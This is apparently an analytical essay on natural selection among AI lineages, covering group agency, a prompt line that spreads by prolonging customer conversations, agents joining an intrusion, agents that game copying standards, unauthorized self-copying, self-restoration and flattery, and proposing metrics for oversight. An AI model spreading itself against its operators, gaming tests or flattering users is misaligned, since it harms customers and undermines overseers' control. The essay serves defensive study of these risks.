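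| Pan and colleagues | Nothing that selection acted on | Exact weights | Single trials | The AI systems, inside a test |

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI lineage that copies itself outside human control and adapts over many generations. The personas come closest to spreading in the open, but no one has shown that they adapt. They also depend on users and on companies that can change or retire the underlying model.

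Hintze expects that the covert spread of a large language model would be easy to detect because the model needs so much storage and computing power, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. This is less reassuring when the unit of selection is a prompt, because a lineage of prompts needs almost no storage or computing power of its own. It could evolve on computers that companies already run and pay for, and the companies might not notice unless they tracked which prompts their agents copied.

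## Deciding whether the population is a collective agent

If a family of prompts spread through thousands of company computers, people would probably say that it was trying to survive. They might mean that every agent has this aim, that the family as a whole has it, or only that prompts become common when they lead to their own continued use. What anyone can do about the spread depends on which of these is true. People can negotiate with an agent, mislead it or punish it, but they can influence selection only by changing what gets copied.

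### Conditions for a group agent

We often talk about companies, courts and states as if they had beliefs and intentions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some of them really do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs.
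2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like goals.
3. It can act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List and Pettit also expect an agent to be reasonably coherent, because it can't use contradictory beliefs to choose what to do. A *group agent* is a collective that meets these conditions as a whole, whether or not its members meet them individually.

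Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. List thinks that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share an intention and all gain from the result. The pedestrians on a street are even further from being a group agent. But a company can be one even if its directors disagree bitterly about what it should do.

Coherence is harder for a group to achieve than it looks. Suppose three AI agents vote on whether to move their work to a new server. All three accept that they should move if the old server is failing and the new one is safe, and otherwise stay.

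| | The old server is failing | The new server is safe | We should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for moving and votes against moving. The agents could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from the result. They would then move, although two of the three think they shouldn't. Formal results that List cites show that a group usually can't stay coherent if it takes its view on each question only from its members' views on that question. A group agent therefore needs some procedure for settling what it thinks, and anyone who suspects that a population of AI systems is a group agent should look for such a procedure.

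List argues that group agents are real because we can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behavior, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. The argument supports group agency only where no simpler explanation works as well.

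He then extends the account to AI. None of the three conditions requires a brain, so electronic systems can meet them, as can organizations made of people. He suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. By the same reasoning, a collection of AI systems could be a group agent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and use them to predict what it will do. For Dennett, whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent. List accepts successful prediction as good evidence that something is an agent but doesn't think it is what makes something an agent.

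The two tests can seem to disagree about the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours to reach its prey and appears to study the ground before it sets off. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes experiments that found no planning. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines. Someone who treated it as a planner would often predict its path correctly but would not expect a change in the lines to lead it astray. Dennett could reply that the intentional stance stops being useful at that point. So the tests agree more closely if we try to predict how a system responds to interference, as well as what it does when left alone. Predicting the response to interference is more relevant for AI, since people who ask whether a population is an agent usually want to interfere with it.

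### Treating evolution as an agent

Biologists often use the language of agency, saying that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold or that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, Okasha thinks that treating an evolved organism as an agent is often justified, but that treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. Selection can produce organisms that behave as if they had goals without having a goal in producing them.

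The same distinction applies to AI. We might reasonably treat an AI agent that schedules meetings as wanting to fill a calendar, and a company might have selected it for doing this well. It doesn't follow that selection among scheduling agents wants anything.

Okasha allows the first use only if the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, normally the organism's own survival and reproduction. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all sperm carrying a Y chromosome. This benefits the X chromosome but harms the fly, which produces far fewer working sperm. Most of the fly's traits, such as its courtship, still serve its own reproduction, but a biologist who treated the fly as a single agent would not understand why it destroys its sperm.

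The customer-service agents have a similar conflict. Most of their prompt helps customers, but the extra line promotes its own copying even when that loses the company business. If we treated the whole fleet as one agent, we would have to say that it both wants and doesn't want to finish a conversation.

Wilson objects that Okasha draws the line too sharply, because we treat people as agents even though a person's goals often conflict, and we could say that a plant "tolerates" the genes that make it sterile. This is a good reason to think of unity as a matter of degree, but we can easily ascribe tolerance after the fact. The description would fit plants with and without such genes equally well, so it doesn't help us predict which plants will be sterile.

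*Capturing the Superorganism* (2009), by the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, makes the requirement more exact for groups. It argues that we can treat a group as if it were an agent maximizing its own fitness only if there is practically no selection within it. This happens either when the members are nearly identical genetically, so that selection has almost no differences to act on, or when something suppresses competition between them. Honeybee workers, for example, eat the eggs that other workers lay, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen.

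Researchers disagree about whether to use such language at all. Gardner (2019) defends it because people are remarkably good at solving problems about agents with goals. Logical problems that stump most people become easy when rephrased this way, so biologists who think about agents notice more patterns than those who think only about gene frequencies. According to the abstract of *Agential thinking*, Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who think this way of "Darwinian paranoia", and Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith had hardly argued for the charge. Gardner and Godfrey-Smith could both be right about AI. Asking what a population would do if it wanted to spread is a quick way to find weaknesses in the controls on it, but finding a weakness doesn't show that the population is looking for it.

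### How a population becomes an individual

Some populations have become new individuals. For example, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants. Biologists call these events *major transitions in individuality*. A transition is *fraternal* if it unites relatives, as in a body whose cells descend from one cell, and *egalitarian* if it unites unrelated partners.

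Selection among groups can't explain how groups first begin to reproduce as groups, because it requires groups that already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey suggests that the environment can supply these properties at first. He imagines a pond where bacteria form mats around reeds, which are spaced so that the mats stay separate. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles the one they came from. The mats therefore reproduce in a limited sense, although the cells have no ability to form a body, and selection can begin to favor cells that make longer-lasting mats.

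His laboratory demonstrated the effect with two strains of bacteria that differed only in color, one red and one green. The researchers filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture, which looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose communities at random, the green strain grew slightly faster and had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, both strains survived because selection among communities outweighed selection within them.

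A company could do something similar without meaning to. If its scheduler copied whole teams of AI agents according to how well each team performed, an agent that helped its team could spread even if it did badly by itself. If it copied individual agents instead, selection would favor those that took credit from their teammates. How much the agents come to resemble a single individual might therefore depend on whether the company copies them as teams or separately.

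Rainey thinks a fraternal transition among human societies is very unlikely, because societies don't leave offspring societies and people would have to obey draconian rules about whom they could live and have children with. He thinks an egalitarian transition between people and AI would be much easier. If every child received a copy of its parents' personal AI, including what it had learned from them, each person and their AI would form a pair whose offspring were similar pairs. Selection could then act on the pairs and make the partners increasingly dependent on each other.

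Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes:

- Large AI systems persist and shape the conditions in which people evolve, without reproducing themselves. Today's language models broadly fit this description.
- AI lineages that do reproduce enter into partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI as part of their development, as in the example of the copied device.

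The first doesn't produce a new individual, because the combination of people and AI never reproduces as a unit. In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea that such systems impose selection on groups of people. Rainey also points out that something that begins as part of an organism can come to harm it. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have escaped the animal in which they arose and now spread between animals as parasites.

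The inherited personal AI is possible in principle, but what it learned from the parents would have to last for a human generation, and companies replace their models every few months or years. If most families use the same few models, their devices may also differ too little for selection to have much effect.

Even a completed transition wouldn't by itself create a group agent. The mats around Rainey's reeds could become individuals in the evolutionary sense without representing anything. Nor does a group agent need to reproduce, since a court can be one without ever producing another court. To decide whether an AI population is an agent, we have to look at how it forms views and acts on them, as well as how it reproduces.

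### Three AI populations

The table applies these tests to three kinds of population.

| | Rival models in a market | Copies of one model | Agents that share a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common representations | None | The same training, but separate conversations | The plan and any shared records |
| Common goals | None | Similar goals in separate tasks | Those in the plan |
| Way of settling disagreements | None | None, unless someone provides one | Depends on the plan |
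| Selection among members | Strong | None in the weights, perhaps strong in the prompts | Depends on what gets copied |
| Likely verdict | Not an agent | Many similar agents | Possibly a group agent |

A market of rival models is the clearest case of a population that is not a collective agent. The companies that sell the models may well be group agents, with boards that settle disputes and plans for the next year. The market's prices respond to what many companies do, but it has no comparable way to settle disputes, and nothing in it represents where the market should go. Customers and sales can explain why flattering models spread, so List's argument gives us no reason to treat the market as an agent. The case would be different if the companies or their models formed a cartel, agreed on targets and punished members that broke them.

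Copies of one model are harder to judge because they satisfy one of Gardner and Grafen's conditions so well. Selection can't act on differences in their weights because there are none, although their prompts can still evolve, as in the customer-service fleet. But being identical doesn't give the copies shared information. A hundred identical thermostats, each in its own house, don't form a group agent that heats the street, because each responds only to the house it is in. Similarly, a copy of a language model that answers one customer may have no information about the other conversations.

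A trait can favor its own copies without making the group an agent. Among red fire ants, workers that carry one version of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognizing them by smell. We can explain the killing by its benefit to that version of the gene, or by the workers' hostility to strangers, without supposing that the colony as a whole has a reason to kill its queens. Similarly, a line in a prompt might make agents give high ratings to other agents with the same line. That would help the line spread while making the company's ratings useless.

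Agents that share a plan are the best candidates for a collective agent. The plan can represent both the present situation and the desired one, and agents can use it to divide up the work. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation joined an intrusion into another company's systems. We can't determine from this count whether they formed a collective agent, because hundreds of agents may do the same thing for the same reason without forming one, and a collective agent can include members who take no part.

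One test is to separate the agents and give each the same information. If they still behave as they did together, their individual goals explain the behavior. If the behavior stops without their shared records, or if new agents use those records to continue unfinished work, the group itself is a more useful part of the explanation.

Okasha also describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson used to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal. The animal should stop acting once it no longer wants the outcome, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for a reward it has learned to dislike is acting from habit. It should also notice when a different action starts to produce the reward. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict for animals in general, but both are useful for AI. If a company announces that long conversations will no longer earn copies, agents that were planning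 to get copied might change at once, while a habit that selection built would persist until other prompts replaced it. An immediate change would show that the individual agents plan, but we would again have to separate them to find out whether they plan as a group.

### Different predictions from the same numbers

How much instances act together can matter more than any other feature of a population. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors an aligned share of 0.29 if the instances choose independently, given a shock probability $p$ of 0.02, an alignment cost $c$ of 0.05, a targeting accuracy $s$ of 0.99 and a self-restoration ratio $h$ of 0.1.

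Now suppose that all instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation, and that they choose to help people with probability $a$. The lineage is then either wholly aligned or wholly self-directed at any given time. If $G(1)$ and $G(0)$ are its expected logarithmic growth rates in these two states, its long-run growth rate is

$$G_{\text{together}}(a)=a\,G(1)+(1-a)\,G(0).$$

This is linear in $a$, so the best $a$ is at one end of its range, and the lineage gains nothing by mixing the two actions over time.

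To find out which end wins, we subtract one growth rate from the other. The yield in normal generations cancels, leaving

$$G(1)-G(0)=p\ln\frac{s+h}{1-s+h}+(1-p)\ln(1-c).$$

With the numbers above, this is

$$0.02\ln\frac{1.09}{0.11}+0.98\ln 0.95\approx 0.0459-0.0503=-0.0044.$$

The result is negative, so selection favors a lineage that never helps people. Helping would protect the lineage during shocks, but this benefit is slightly smaller than the disadvantage of helping in normal times.

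Lo and Zhao reach the same conclusion in an appendix on coordinated action. They prove that selection favors full alignment in such a lineage only if

$$h\le\frac{s-(1-s)K}{K-1},\qquad K=(1-c)^{-(1-p)/p}.$$

Here $K\approx12.3$, so the limit is about 0.076, and the lineage's self-restoration ratio of 0.1 exceeds it. Independent instances would keep some alignment up to a ratio of 0.39, so alignment is much easier to lose when instances act together.

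It can also produce more alignment, as the table shows for small changes in the numbers.

| Self-restoration ratio | Shock probability | Aligned share if independent | Aligned share if acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the shock probability from 2 to 2.2 percent hardly affects independent instances but turns a coordinated lineage from wholly self-directed to wholly aligned. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would expect gradual changes and might be surprised by a sudden one. In a coordinated lineage, small improvements in how people reward AI could have no effect for a long time and then a very large one.

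Instances can act alike without being a group agent, though. A group agent with a shared plan could assign 29 percent of its instances to helping people and the rest to copying themselves. It would then grow as fast as the best independent lineage, about 1.1 percent per generation faster than one that never helps. If it could also foresee shocks, it would help people only in the 2 percent of generations when a shock was coming, and would grow about 4.7 percent faster than a lineage that never helps. So with the same incentives, we could expect 29 percent of instances to be aligned if they are independent and none if they all follow one habit, while a group that plans ahead would help only when a shock is coming.

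Which of these applies depends on how people deploy the model. Lo and Zhao consider independence most natural when the instances are separately deployed copies, and only an approximation when several instances work together in a larger system. Even separate copies may act alike if they share weights and face the same situation. But a lineage of identical actors loses 1.1 percent per generation to one with the right mixture, so selection will work against uniformity unless acting together brings some other advantage.

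### Returning to the same state

The most persuasive reason to call a population an agent is that it seems to recover from interference. If people remove some members, others take their place, and the population returns to where it was heading. Critch described companies in this way, though he didn't conclude that the process was an agent. *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way. This definition doesn't require a separate agent inside the system, so it can apply to a whole population.

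The customer-service fleet fits it well. When the extra line gives a 20 percent advantage and one copy in ten loses the line, carriers settle at 40 percent of the fleet. If engineers cut that share to 20 percent by replacing half of the carriers with ordinary agents, it is back to 35 percent after about 25 nights and still rising. If they instead add the line to agents until 80 percent have it, the share falls to about 45 percent in 20 nights. An observer who knew nothing about the scheduler might think that somebody was deliberately keeping the share at 40 percent.

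Yet nothing in the fleet represents the 40 percent figure, which is just the share at which the gain from extra copying balances the loss from faulty copying. If engineers repaired half of the copying faults, the share would settle at 70 percent, whereas an agent that wanted 40 percent would try to bring it back down. The fleet returns to the same share after some disturbances, but others change the share at which it settles.

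Philosophers of biology met this problem decades ago when they tried to define goals by behavior. They noticed that organisms reach the same end by different routes and in spite of obstacles, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha argues that no behavioral definition has excluded the marble while also identifying a single goal and allowing for failure. A salmon, for example, may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. The stream can't be pulling the salmon, so the explanation has to involve something inside the fish. For this reason, Okasha thinks an inner representation of the goal is the most promising sign that something has a goal.

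Flint's account withstands this objection because it doesn't define agency. It counts even a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, so it can't show that a population is a group agent just because the population returns to the same state. It does show that we shouldn't expect a population to be easy to change just because there is no agent, since a ball in a deep valley is hard to dislodge even though nobody is holding it there.

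### What to do about an agent or a process

Bargaining with a group requires someone who can accept an offer on its behalf and make the members keep to it. Suppose one of the customer-service agents, when asked, promises to stop prolonging conversations. If the fleet were a group agent and this agent represented it, the promise might change how the fleet behaves. But the fleet isn't one, so the promise applies only to that conversation, and that night the scheduler copies the same prompt as before. Similarly, no one can accept an offer on behalf of a whole market of rival models, although each company in it can accept one for itself.

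Holding a group responsible requires even more. List says that a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on its judgment, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over its choices. A process of selection meets these conditions no better than a hurricane does, but a well-organized company can meet them. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no one was ever held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap.

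He worries that AI will create similar gaps, and proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or people who legally represent it, can answer for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, replies that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous given the technical challenges, and that there are other ways to check its quality. The proposal is also hard to apply to a population without any group agent, because there is no system to license or blame. Responsibility then has to rest with people, such as those who designed the copying rule, approved it or kept it running. The customer-service company would still be responsible for the extra line, even though the line evolved.

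Disrupting a group agent means attacking whatever holds it together. If agents coordinate through a shared file, deleting the file may do more than shutting down half of them, because the remaining half could use the file to instruct replacements. Neither step does much against selection, because removing the current carriers of a trait leaves room for new ones as long as the trait still helps variants get copied. People have to change how variants get copied, what their successors inherit or which behavior is rewarded with resources. For the fleet, that could mean choosing prompts by whether the agents using them solved customers' problems, or starting every new agent from a prompt that an engineer has checked.

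Those measures can fail against agents that plan. If the company announces a new standard for copying, agents that care about being copied can study it and appear to meet it long before selection could work. The company would then need to keep some tests secret and prevent the agents from sharing what they learn about the tests.

People will often have to act before they know whether the population is a collective agent, but some measures make sense either way. List suggests *strict liability*, under which owners must pay for the harm their AI does even if nobody was at fault. The threat of paying falls on a person or company that can respond to it, and systems that cause expensive harm become less attractive to copy. The ability to stop all copying at once is also useful in either case, because it hinders both a plan that depends on new members and a trait that depends on new carriers.

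The choice can also differ between levels. A company can be a group agent, run a fleet that is not one, and compete in a market where selection favors companies with similar fleets. In that case it makes sense to negotiate with the company, change the fleet's copying rule, and alter what the market rewards.

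## Indicators that selection is at work, and how to read them

A company can't correct a bad copying rule until it notices what the rule favors. Safety teams already test models individually and check agents' messages for signs of a shared plan. Selection should count as a separate category of risk only if measuring it reveals problems that these two methods miss.

The customer-service fleet has this problem. Suppose the company tests each version of its prompt today and again in 12 days. Every version behaves as before, and a search of the agents' messages finds no plan. But by then half of the agents have the extra line in their prompts, up from 10 percent today. The company has to count how many agents run each prompt on both dates to discover this.

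*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes another harm that a single test could miss. The researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If accuracy fell by the same proportion each time, each rewrite removed only about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, and a tester who looked at one rewrite might accept that loss.

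But there was no selection among the articles. In the Price equation, the whole decline falls under the second term, which is the change between parent and successor. Harm measured in a population can therefore have nothing to do with selection, so we need to measure the two terms separately.

### Two proposals for assessing selection

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists "selection pressures" among seven risk factors, which also include network effects and information asymmetries. It compares the training of one model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. But it also counts training as a selection pressure, currently the most salient one. In that sense nearly every AI model is under selection pressure, so a regulator can't use the label alone to decide which populations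 to watch. The narrower definition used here requires variants that leave different numbers of successors.

Hammond and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure the intensity of selection, though the result usually applies only to the population and domain studied. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of AI agents played a cooperation game over several generations and could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, and those based on Gemini often stayed below 60 percent. An engineer who measured selection in one fleet could therefore badly misjudge a fleet that runs on another model.

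Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. It would look for five properties:

- **Replication.** The system can create new instances without a person.
- **Inheritance.** Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist.
- **Variation.** Something changes what persists, for example by rewriting it, fine-tuning it or merging models.
- **Selection.** Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales, survival or evasion affect what persists.
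- **Access.** The system can use browsers, command lines, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

The first four correspond closely to reproduction and Lewontin's three conditions. The fifth concerns how much the system could do with them.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. They would make release depend on explicit thresholds. The system must not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, and every variant must carry a signature that the developer can revoke. An independent log must record risky tool calls, and the system must pass prespecified shutdown tests under conditions that differ from its training.

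These thresholds are mostly yes-or-no conditions, and they suit systems that might escape. The customer-service fleet could meet all of them. Its agents don't buy computing power, and the company could sign every prompt and keep the power to revoke it. The extra line would spread anyway, because the company's own scheduler copies it. The lineage records would help more, because they could show an engineer that prompts with the line were multiplying. But someone would have to decide which numbers to extract and compare over time.

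### Five quantities to measure

The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao, together with the Price equation, suggest five quantities that could indicate selection. These are proposals, not established safety measures.

| Quantity | Data needed | Who holds the data | What a rise would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copying outside human control | All new copies, and which of them a responsible person approved and could stop | Cloud providers, data-center owners, model platforms | The population is moving towards an ecosystem setting |
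| Successors per instance | The parent, start date and end date of each instance | Operators of agent fleets, model platforms | The lineage is growing faster, though perhaps no faster than its rivals |
| Covariance between a trait and growth in use | Each variant's score for the trait, and its use on two dates | Evaluators hold scores; developers and sellers hold figures on use | Selection favors the trait, or something that goes with it, more strongly |
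| Accuracy with which people reward good behavior | Audits of real benefit, matched to decisions about rewards and restoration | Auditors, customers, operators | Helping people gives a variant a larger advantage |
| Self-restoration relative to human restoration | How many instances recover with and without people after a failure | Operators, cloud providers | Variants have less to gain from helping people |

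Copying outside human control is the hardest to count, because the copies that matter most may be hidden. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times, and defenders could do something similar. If one search of data centers finds 40 unauthorized copies and an independent search finds 50, with 20 copies in both, the estimated total is

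$$\frac{40\times50}{20}=100.$$

Copies that hide well from one search probably hide well from the other too, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate. The method also helps to interpret a rise in the number of copies found. If later searches find 60 and 75 copies, with 45 in both, the estimate is still 100, which suggests that the defenders have become better at searching and the population hasn't grown.

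Successors are easier to count where developers publish their models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations (versions with less precise weights that need less memory). Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and the remaining 128 models all descend from those two.

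The average number of children in this tree is 146 divided by 147, or just under 1. We can't learn anything about Granite from this, because any family tree with one founder and one parent for every later model has one fewer link than it has models. A useful figure would cover a fixed period, such as the first six months after release, and be compared with the rest of the population. If a lineage's successors per instance rise from 1.2 to 1.5 while the population's average rises from 1.0 to 1.4, its relative fitness falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. The lineage grows faster than before, but its advantage over the rest of the population shrinks. For copies outside human control, the absolute figure matters too, because if it is above 1, they multiply even if nobody helps them.

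To measure how accurately people reward good behavior, an auditor needs to know both how often people restore helpful agents after a failure and how often they restore unhelpful ones. Suppose that 95 percent of a company's agents really help customers, and that the company restores every agent that fails. It has made the right decision 95 percent of the time, but helping customers gives an agent no advantage because the unhelpful agents come back too. In Lo and Zhao's model, the gap between the two rates creates the incentive. If the rates are 80 and 20 percent, the targeting accuracy is 80 percent, which is slightly too low for selection to favor any alignment in their example with a self-restoration ratio of 0.1.

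A company could measure the self-restoration ratio by shutting down 1,000 test instances and counting how many recover without human help. It would then repeat the shutdown with automatic recovery turned off and engineers trying to restore every instance. If 60 recover by themselves and the engineers restore 600, the ratio is 0.1. The ratio can rise because the AI systems get better at recovering or because the engineers get worse at restoring them, for instance when the company lays off its most experienced engineers.

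Even ordinary backup software raises the ratio if it restores every agent regardless of its behavior. The company may still want backups because customers need a working service, but it could preserve some of the incentive by making the software check an agent's record before restoring it.

### Diagnosing a rise in flattery

Suppose two models share a market equally. In a test of flattery, model A flatters users in 20 percent of conversations and model B in 40 percent. Over the next six months, some users move from A to B, and both developers retrain their models.

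| | Flattery before | Share of use before | Share of use after | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 50% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Average, weighted by use | 0.30 | | | 0.40 |

If we take use as the measure of copying, the Price equation divides the rise as follows:

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{(0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.4)-0.30}_{\text{selection: }0.02}+\underbrace{0.4\times0.08+0.6\times0.08}_{\text{retraining: }0.08}=0.10.$$

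The first term is how much the average would have risen if users had moved but neither model had changed. The covariance equals this amount. A's relative fitness is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, so each model contributes $0.5\times0.2\times0.1=0.01$ to the covariance, for a total of 0.02.

Someone who tested the models one at a time would find that each had become more flattering by 0.08 but would miss the 0.02 from the change in use. With only the average, an observer would see a rise of 0.10 and might blame users for all of it. On these figures, a regulator should look first at how the developers retrain their models. Selection between the two original models could add at most 0.10 to the average, even if every user moved to B.

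The 0.02 doesn't prove that users like flattery. B might also be faster or cheaper, in which case flattery spread because it came with something users wanted. With many models, an analyst could compare those that perform equally well and cost the same. With only two models, the analyst could offer users versions of one model that differ only in how much they flatter.

### Selection hidden in retraining

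Part of the equation's 0.08 retraining term may also be due to selection. Suppose each developer trained four candidate successors, tried them on users and released the one with the best ratings. A's candidates scored 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28 for flattery, and B's scored 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48. The average candidate was 0.02 more flattering than its parent. The other 0.06 arose because both developers released their most flattering candidate.

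Selection then accounts for 0.08 of the total rise of 0.10, instead of 0.02. The regulator would still begin with the developers, but would ask how they choose what to release. Changing the training data would do little about the 0.06, because the developers would still pick the most flattering candidate. To reduce it, they would have to stop relying on user ratings to choose what to release. Luck could also explain the pattern. If two developers each picked one of four candidates at random, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that both picked the most flattering, so the regulator would want to see several rounds of releases.

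*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which is about how societies use resources, divides the selection term of the Price equation in a way that fits this case:

$$S=\mathrm{Cov}(w_g,z_g)+\big\langle\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ig},z_{ig})\big\rangle.$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, $z$ is the trait, $g$ labels groups, $i$ labels individuals within them, and angle brackets denote an average over groups. If each developer's candidates form a group, the first term is 0.02, from users choosing between developers, and the second is 0.06, from developers choosing among their candidates. The remaining 0.02 is the average change that training produced before anyone chose.

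That study also counts imitators as descendants, which matters because developers copy one another's methods. If a company that trains on user ratings gains customers and three rivals adopt its method, the method has three descendants, even though the company's models have none. Measuring selection among methods would require knowing which ones each developer tried, dropped or borrowed, and few people outside the companies have that information.

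### Telling selection from other causes

A harmful trait can become common through selection, deliberate planning by agents, ordinary training or market pressure. These causes differ in where the change first appears and in what should stop it.

| Cause | Where the change appears | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | In the shares of variants, while each variant tests as before | Choosing at random which variants to copy |
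| Planning | In behavior, soon after agents learn what will get them copied | Keeping that information from them |
| Ordinary training | In each retrained model, when the developer updates it | Freezing the weights |
| Market pressure | In companies' decisions, perhaps before any company has lost customers | A rule or agreement that binds all the rivals |

Market pressure is easy to confuse with selection because the two often occur together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes them because competitive pressure can exist even where adaptation is impossible. Selection can also occur without market pressure. It spread the extra line through the customer-service fleet whether or not the company had competitors.

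The best evidence comes from an experiment. A company could turn off selection in part of its fleet, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in some of their populations. Suppose the customer-service company sets aside 100 agents, ten of which carry the extra line, and copies them at random for ten nights. Chance will typically move the carriers' share by about 9 percentage points. In the rest of the fleet, where the scheduler still favors long conversations, the share should rise from 10 to about 41 percent. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to chance. If the share rose equally in both groups, the cause would have to be something other than the scheduler's preference.

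When an experiment isn't possible, the size of the change can still rule out some explanations. Selection among existing variants, which Lo and Zhao separate from inherited learning, can't push the average above the highest score among them. If every model in a market flatters users in at most 40 percent of conversations and the average later reaches 45 percent, training, editing or new variants must have contributed. Selection may still have played a part by favoring new variants once they appeared.

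The Hugging Face data show how hard this is in practice. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, such as license, language and task. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. If developers changed their models in random directions, we would expect the opposite. The models also moved from supporting many languages towards only English, and from restrictive licenses towards permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms.

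Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressure from the market or developers' habits. That is plausible, but similar changes from parent to child belong to the second term of the Price equation, the transmission term. To attribute the move towards English to selection, we would also need to know whether English-only models leave more successors than multilingual ones.

### How the measurements can mislead

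The most basic mistake is to measure the wrong thing. On Hugging Face, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev had the most children, or models derived directly from it. Downloads are closer to a measure of copies in use, and children are closer to a measure of influence on later designs, so the right choice depends on which the researcher wants to forecast.

Sometimes the right unit is the combination of model and prompt. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a general direction for prompting it. A user compared results with a random peer and was more likely to copy both of the peer's choices if the peer had done better. At the selection intensity used in the simulation, the probability of copying was 50 percent when the two did equally well and about 73 percent when the peer was ahead by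 one unit of payoff. If model X does well only with prompt P, X may seem to have no advantage when we record only models, because the users who pair it with other prompts do badly.

The simulated population also kept fluctuating around a balance, because selection pushed it towards certain approaches while random changes introduced others. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that selection has stopped, and neither did the extra line's steady share of 40 percent.

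Counting only survivors can reverse which type of agent appears to leave more successors. Suppose a platform hosts ten flattering agents and ten plain ones. The platform removes eight of the flattering agents before they leave any successors, and the other two leave five each. All ten plain agents survive and leave an average of 1.2 successors each. Among survivors, the flattering agents average more successors, 5 to 1.2, but across all the original agents they average fewer, 1 to 1.2.

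| | Successors per agent, survivors only | Successors per agent, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Someone who looked at the platform afterward would conclude that selection strongly favors flattery, when it actually slightly favors plain speaking. Lineage records therefore have to include withdrawn variants, which a snapshot of a public platform leaves out. Creation dates can also mislead. Hugging Face began recording them on March 2, 2022, and assigned that date to every older model, so anyone who calculated growth from the raw dates would find an enormous burst of new models on that day.

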